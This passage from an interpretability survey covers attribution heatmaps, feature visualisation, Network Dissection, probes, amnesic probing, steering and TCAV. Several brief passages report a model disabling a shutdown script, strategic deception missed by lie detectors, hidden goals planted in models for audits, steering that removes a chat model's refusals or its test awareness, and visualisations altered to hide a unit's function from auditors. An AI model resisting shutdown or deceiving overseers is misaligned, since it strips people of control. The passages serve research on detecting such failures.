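A network's weights can be stored indefinitely, so researchers can apply a new interpretability method to an old model. An explanation built into the architecture is harder to upgrade, because it reflects what the designers knew when they built it. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers could identify millions of concepts in a model and trace some of its reasoning steps, and that neither had been possible a year earlier.

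Later analysis can also correct earlier analysis. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on *group operations*, such as working out the result of two shuffles in a row. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in terms of matrices that represent the shuffles. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on certain subsets of the shuffles. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. Science should progress this way, but anyone who relied on the 2023 explanation would have had an incomplete account, even though the networks were tiny and researchers had studied them closely.

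### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Supporters of post-hoc interpretation disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. *Ambitious interpretability* aims to reverse-engineer the whole network and arrive at a theory that predicts its behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the researcher Leo Gao argued for this approach in 2025 on the grounds that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception. Its supporters use two main tests to measure progress. A description of a feature should predict when the feature is active, and a *circuit*, meaning a small set of connected components, should be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Current methods do poorly on strict versions of these tests, so supporters plan to start with looser versions and tighten them over time. Gao acknowledges that today's tools fall far short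 of the goal.

Researchers who practise *pragmatic interpretability* try to answer particular safety questions and judge a method by whether it helps. Google DeepMind's team announced in late 2025 that it had moved to this approach from the ambitious programme. Nanda and colleagues now base their work on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know the goal, try to discover it.

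The team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that search for a network's features automatically. It spent much of 2024 on them, and for months it measured success by how accurately they reproduced the network's activations. It then found that better scores were a poor guide to whether the tools were useful. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that on practical tasks, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than much simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Their strength in discovery fits the argument from unlisted concepts.

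The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises Nanda's position as a hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough if other safety techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would leave 19% of the concepts undetected on average. A supporter of the ambitious programme would object that these could include a deceptive plan.

One difficulty with the pragmatic version is that a proxy can mislead. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. They also concede that undirected basic research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and think that some of the field should pursue it.

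Another difficulty is that the most useful method may not involve the network's internals at all. Nanda's team investigated why Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Nanda and colleagues say that their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and here it comes close to the view that networks should be judged by their tested performance.

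Amodei's MRI lies between the two programmes. It requires broad coverage of a model's problems but not a complete theory of the model. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In 2025, Amodei opposed requiring such scans by law because it wasn't clear what the law should require companies to do. He preferred making companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

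### What the view has to show

Post-hoc explanations have to be faithful to the network, and nothing in training ensures that they are. Many current tools, including sparse autoencoders, replace part of the network with a more readable approximation. Networks with the same outputs can differ internally, so Barez and colleagues warn that the approximation may contain features or circuits that the original network lacks, and omit ones that it has. Rudin's objection to models that imitate black boxes therefore also applies to some mechanistic methods. To answer it, researchers have to change the corresponding parts of the original network and check that its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

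The explanations also have to cover enough of the network. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% at most. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still concluded that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. They recommend that researchers state what they examined. For example, researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest influence scores, rather than that no such circuit exists.

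How much of a network researchers need to understand depends on the claim they are making. They can establish that a model has a hidden goal with a single well-tested finding, even if they don't understand the rest of the network. To establish that it has no hidden goal, they would need an argument that also covers the parts they haven't examined.

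## Explaining predictions by input attribution and units by visualisation

*Attribution* and *unit visualisation* are two of the oldest kinds of post-hoc interpretation, and both produce pictures. Attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to one output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, or *saliency map*. Unit visualisation shows what kind of image activates a particular unit. Researchers can apply either method to almost any trained image network, but a convincing picture can still misrepresent the network.

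### Gradients and saturation

The simplest attribution is the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, trace saliency maps back to this idea. If f(x) is the network's score for "cat" and xᵢ is the value of pixel i, the attribution is

Eᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A gradient of 3 means that raising the pixel's value by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.03. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel.

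Since the gradient only describes very small changes, it can miss an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0. Large networks *saturate* in the same way. Once an image clearly shows a cat, a little more evidence hardly changes the score.

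Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's solution, *integrated gradients*, compares the input with a *baseline* x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line from the baseline 0 to the input 2 is x = 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For a large network, averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line usually gives a good approximation.

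The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. They also satisfy *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this desirable because the credit for an output shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of the implementation. But integrated gradients therefore can't distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different procedures, and neither can the plain gradient.

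### Why the baseline matters

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help anyone choose one. If the baseline in the example is 1 instead of 0, the attribution drops from 1 to 0, because f(1) and f(2) are equal. Both attributions are correct, since each measures the difference between f(2) and the output at its own baseline.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in Distill, shows how the baseline affects attributions for images. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of a killer whale receive no attribution even if the network relies on them. In medical data, a value of zero may be meaningful. A patient with a blood sugar level of 0 would be in mortal danger, but with a baseline of 0, blood sugar would receive no attribution for the predicted risk.

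The article compares several alternatives, each with a drawback. An image as different as possible from the original does not cause any one colour to be overlooked, but it contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy gives more weight to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise may match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images solves that problem, but someone still has to choose the kind of noise.

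### Occlusion, SHAP and Grad-CAM

*Occlusion* covers one patch of the image at a time, for example with a grey square, and records how far the class score falls. This directly measures the effect of a change, but the grey square is also a baseline, and the method can miss redundant evidence. If a network needs only one of a cat's two ears, covering either one alone doesn't lower the score.

*SHAP* borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Starting from a baseline, it switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and credits each input with the resulting change in the output. It then averages the credit over all possible orders. Suppose the output is the smaller of a and b, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are a = 1 and b = 3. The output stays at 0 until both inputs have been switched, so the input switched last gets the full credit of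 1. Each input is last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2 on average. Integrated gradients give all the credit to a, because a is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

For an image of 100 × 100 pixels there are 10,000! orders, so SHAP has to approximate the average. It also runs the network on mixtures of the image and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

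*Grad-CAM* works with the activation maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each channel k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over all Z positions in the channel's map Aₖ. They then add up the weighted maps and remove negative values:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, one channel has an activation of 4 at the cat's ears and another has an activation of 3 at the dog's muzzle. For the class "cat", their weights are 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 2 at the ears and −3 at the muzzle. ReLU changes the −3 to 0, so only the ears appear on the heatmap.

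In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of 14 × 14 cells, which they stretch over the image. The map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether the stripes or the ears mattered. For more detail, they multiply it by the output of *guided backpropagation*, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Guided backpropagation by itself produced sharp but nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog". Grad-CAM's maps differed between the classes and closely resembled occlusion maps, while requiring a small fraction of the computation. This agreement is encouraging because occlusion measures what happens to the prediction when part of the image changes.

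### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap that outlines the object in a photograph looks right to a person whether or not the network used the object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights of image classifiers such as Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks can only guess on new images, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

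The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for the trained network and a random one, so a doctor could not have used them to check what the network had learned.

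With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had received random weights, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the input, so the heatmap keeps the shape of the image. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are. A white pixel with a value of 1 might go from 0.3 to −0.5, which reverses its meaning but leaves it visible on a map that shows only the size of each attribution.

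Other attribution methods share this problem with integrated gradients. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that if a network is smooth enough, any attribution method that meets three commonly required conditions, including completeness, stays close to gradient × input. Switching to another such method is therefore unlikely to help much. Integrated gradients and gradient × input can still differ in the saturation example because it has a sharp bend between the baseline and the input.

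The tests can show that a method is unsuitable, but a method that passes may still be wrong, since a heatmap can depend on the weights without describing them correctly. Later results for Grad-CAM are less favourable. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which common methods, including Grad-CAM, often failed on criteria such as reproducibility and sensitivity to the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), however, describes a transformer designed to explain its classifications by image patches. Its heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

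### Removing the pixels that seem important

A more direct test is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions and see how quickly the class score falls. However, deletion also creates an image unlike any in the training data, and this alone can lower the score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect is. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

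Hooker and colleagues therefore built retraining into their test, which they called *remove and retrain*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and trained five new networks from scratch on each version of the dataset. The better a method is at finding informative pixels, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be. These are the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

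| Method used to rank the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |

The three basic attribution methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds noise to the image 15 times and averages the squared gradients, did far better. Results on datasets of birds and food were broadly similar.

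The basic methods' poor results partly reflect the shape of the removed area. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a new network can often reconstruct from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on a dataset of small images. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, was among the best methods. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its results to the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps.

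Retraining also changes the network being tested. Suppose a network recognises cows by their bodies and ignores the grass, and a heatmap correctly highlights the bodies. A network retrained on images without the bodies may learn to use the grass and stay accurate. The heatmap would then get a poor score even though it was right about the original network. Remove and retrain measures which pixels carry information about the label, and these may not be the pixels the original network used.

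Without retraining, the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even in linear models. For example, if f = 2a + b with a = 1 and b = 4, setting a to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting b to zero lowers it by 4, so b seems more important, as gradient × input would predict. But adding noise to a changes the output twice as much as adding the same amount to b, so a seems more important, as the plain gradient would predict. Researchers can therefore favour a method, deliberately or not, through their choice of replacement.

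The reverse test starts from an empty image and inserts the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from images far from anything in the training data. To partly fix this, they generated a replacement image that produces no activation in the network's second-to-last layer. It balanced removing information with keeping the images realistic better than the usual replacements, none of which did this well. Because this image depends on the network, comparisons between networks would use different replacements.

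Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the evidence is. A bright spot on a bird's head could mean that the network used the beak's colour or shape, or the eye. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces a separate heatmap for each named concept, such as "yellow beak". The program generates a list of attributes for each class, finds matching regions in images, and looks for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to each attribute. To measure a concept's importance, it blanks out the region and records the relative fall in the class probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%. Elisha and colleagues report better scores than existing heatmap and concept methods on several tests of faithfulness. However, they blank out regions by setting them to zero, so the choice of baseline still matters, and the method can only name concepts on its list.

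### What makes a unit active

Attribution starts from one image, while unit visualisation starts from one neuron and looks for images that activate it. The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. If they all show dogs, the neuron may detect dogs, but if all the dogs stand on grass, it may detect grass instead.

*Feature visualisation* tries to avoid such coincidences by generating an image. It starts with random pixels and uses the gradient to change them step by step so that the unit's activation rises, while the weights stay fixed. For example, the filter −1 1 −1 detects isolated bright pixels. For the pixels 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, its activation is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3. The gradient is −1 for the outer pixels and 1 for the middle one, so the procedure darkens the outer pixels and brightens the middle one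 until they reach 0, 1 and 0, which is the pattern the filter detects.

In deep layers, the same procedure usually produces something close to noise. Researchers therefore add a *regulariser* R, a penalty for images that look unnatural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. A regulariser might penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels. Researchers also commonly shift or rotate the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements remain. These additions make the pictures much easier to recognise, but part of what a viewer recognises then comes from the researchers' choices and not from the unit.

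Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from feature visualisations. Participants saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, either generated images or photographs that strongly activated or suppressed it. They then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate the unit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

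The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that earlier researchers had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones.

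Generated images therefore contain information about a unit, but a simple search through a photo collection is more useful for predicting its response to photographs. The accuracy figures are best read as upper limits, because Borowski and colleagues chose the new photographs from the extremes of high and low activation. Someone with a rough idea of what the unit detects can tell these apart without knowing how it responds to the many images in between.

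Generated images can also be entirely misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), by Geirhos and colleagues, shows that someone can alter a network so that its feature visualisations have nothing to do with how its units normally behave. This is possible because feature visualisation searches for the highest activation over all possible images. Suppose a unit detects faces in photographs, where its activation never exceeds 10, but reaches 1,000 on a pattern of stripes that never occurs in photographs. Feature visualisation will tend to produce the stripes. A dishonest developer could use this to hide a unit's function from an auditor. The auditor could partly guard against this by also checking the unit's response to ordinary photographs, which would show that it detects faces.

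### Matching units to labelled concepts

Looking at pictures unit by unit is slow, and people may disagree about what they see. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the process with a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects, most of them down to the pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold. If M is this area and L is the area labelled with a concept, the score is the *intersection over union*, summed over the images:

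IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

If a unit marks 60 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 100 and they share 20, the union is 60 + 100 − 20 = 140 and the score is 20/140, or 0.14. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of 8% of either area is enough when the two are equally large. But it is well above chance, because two areas that each cover a random 0.5% of all positions would score only about 0.0025.

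To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed human raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. They first identified the units for which raters accepted a description written by a person, and then asked whether the automatic label for these units was also accurate:

| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted human description | Automatic labels that raters accepted for these units |
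|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% |

About 138 of the 256 units in the fifth layer (54%) had both an accepted human description and an accepted automatic label, compared with about 21 of 96 (22%) in the first layer. The first layer's share was lower partly because the collection had too few concepts for simple patterns. Colours and textures dominated the lower layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

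Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are worth studying. They replaced the fifth layer's 256 activations with 256 random combinations of them that contained exactly the same information, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Units in this network therefore match human concepts far more often than random combinations do, even though a network could work just as well with the combinations.

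A label from Network Dissection can still be misleading about what a unit does. The method ignores 99.5% of the unit's activations, and if several concepts pass the threshold it keeps only the best match, so a polysemantic neuron can appear to have one meaning. It also can't find a concept that nobody labelled. For example, a unit that a person had described as responding to horizontal lines received the label "crosswalk". The score only measures where a unit is active, not whether the rest of the network uses that activity.

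### From single pictures to the whole network

Heatmaps are most useful for finding suspicious cases. If a network diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, an engineer can cover the label and see whether the diagnosis changes. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for such triage and debugging, but consider it insufficient for explaining the network's internal computation. Similarly, photographs that strongly activate a unit suggest what it detects, and an engineer can test the suggestion on new images.

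Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, place *semi-local* explanations between local and global ones. A semi-local explanation covers a group of inputs, such as all images of one bird species. Many software tools combine local explanations into a global one by averaging the size of each input feature's attributions over a whole dataset. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, call the results "makeshift" because the underlying methods were not designed to give a global view.

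A small example shows what the average can hide. Suppose two networks have the same two units, A and B, which are each either 0 or 1. The first network outputs 0.5A + 0.5B. The second outputs 1 if exactly one of the units is active, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0 for both units, SHAP gives these attributions to A and B:

| A, B | First network's output | Attributions | Second network's output | Attributions |
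|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Units A and B each have an average attribution of 0.25 in both networks. But when both units are active, the first network gives its highest output and the second gives its lowest.

Unit visualisation doesn't distinguish the two networks either. Unit A responds to the same images in both networks, and so does unit B, so each unit's top photographs, generated images and Network Dissection labels would be the same in both. The networks differ only in how the next layer combines the units. A global explanation would have to describe these combinations throughout the network, which a complete gallery of its units would not show.

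## Probing layers and testing concept directions

A researcher who already has a property in mind can test for it in a whole layer at once, instead of guessing from heatmaps or pictures of units which property the network encodes. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations. If the probe finds a direction that corresponds to the property, the researcher can also move the activations along that direction and see whether the output changes.

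### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of an image network encodes the difference between indoor and outdoor scenes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label a set of photographs as indoor or outdoor.
2. Run them through the trained network without changing its weights, and save the layer's activations for each photograph.
3. Fit a linear classifier to most of the saved activations.
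4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the remaining photographs.

The classifier computes softmax(Wh + b) from activations h, and training it adjusts only W and b. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the property becomes readable.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network. The property they tested was the class that the network itself had to predict. One of their networks was ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

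| Position of the probe | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| After block 1 | 94% |
| After block 4 | 87% |
| After block 8 | 77% |
| After block 12 | 57% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The probes' error fell at 15 of the 16 blocks, although the training loss depends directly only on the last layer's output. Some of the drop may come from the set-up, because Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number to keep the probes small. Later blocks have more channels (2,048 at the end, compared with 256 at the start), which gave their probes more inputs. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each.

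A layer can't contain more information about the image than the layers that feed it, but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and the property is that exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier given a and b can get at most three of the four cases right. If the next layer has the units p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1), the property equals p − 2q, so a linear probe can detect it perfectly. Low accuracy at the earlier layer therefore didn't mean that the information was missing.

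A probe's high accuracy doesn't always mean that training produced the information it uses. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Researchers therefore need to compare probe results from a trained network with those from an untrained one.

Other properties can be easiest to detect well before the last layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues probed language models for whether a statement was true. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, probes on the middle layers gave the best predictions.

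### Information that is present but unused

Suppose a layer has activations h = (c, y) and the network's output weights are (0, 1), so the output is 0 × c + 1 × y = y. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads c with perfect accuracy, but changing c doesn't affect the output. In a real network, c might be left over from an earlier step of the computation.

Probe accuracy therefore shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as one reason to build interpretability into training. Researchers who work with ordinary networks use control tasks to test how much of the accuracy is due to the probe itself, and interventions to test whether the information affects the output.

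### Control tasks

A powerful probe may learn the property from its own training examples instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Ran" might always have tag 12 and "house" tag 3, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

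| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large one learns arbitrary tags almost as well, so its success is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe on both tasks.

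This explanation also points to a weakness of the method, because the control score depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

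Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. The paper measures performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the layers the paper concentrates on, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain their success.

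### Removing or changing the property

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove the property from the activations and watch the output. If w is the probe's direction, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For h = (c, y) and w = (1, 0), this gives (0, y). With output weights (0, 1), the output stays at y, so the test correctly shows that c is unused. With weights (1, 1), the output would change from c + y to y.

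Properties often lie along many directions. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They applied the method to the final representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

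| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

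The result for parts of speech is strong evidence that BERT uses this information. Removing it did far more damage than removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the final step. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors destroys nearly everything, and supplying the correct relation restored accuracy only to 73.8%.

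A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not harm word prediction, so information can be present in a network without being used. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

Whether a network uses a property can also depend on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, its accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance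 never proves that information is unused, since the network may have a second copy of it or another way to reach the same output.

Researchers can also change a property instead of removing it. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs, one with the property and one without, and copy the part of the activations along the probe's direction from one run to the other. Suppose the output is 2c + y, and two inputs have the activations (c, y) = (1, 1) and (0, 1), which give outputs of 3 and 1. Copying c = 1 into the second run raises its output from 1 to 3, so c accounts for the whole difference.

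*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations. Anthropic's researchers used it to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs. Barez and colleagues describe work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who compared prompts that a chat model refused with prompts that it answered, and used the resulting direction to strongly change the model's tendency to refuse.

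Successful steering can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a concept. Suppose a network has activations (c, y) and outputs y, and that y averages 0.9 on inputs with c = 1 and 0.1 on inputs with c = 0. The difference in average activations is (1, 0.8). Adding it to the activations raises the output by 0.8, even though c has no effect on the output, because it also changes y, which is correlated with c. Choosing examples in which c and y vary independently would prevent this, but in a large network nobody knows all the properties that need balancing.

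### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined probes with gradients to measure how a concept affects a whole class of predictions. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for the two sets. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

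If f is the class score as a function of the layer's activations h, the sensitivity of the prediction for an image is the *directional derivative*:

S = ∇f(h) · v

This is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move a small step towards "striped". The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images in the class with S above zero. For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and there are four photographs of zebras:

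| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | Yes |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | No |

The TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75.

Any set of pictures produces some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a misleading result in which dots seemed important for zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another.

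Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how reliable the captions were for each network. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each relied on the image. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

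TCAV helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often rated mild cases (level 1) as level 2. It showed that a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 had a fairly high influence on level 1 predictions. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for level 1.

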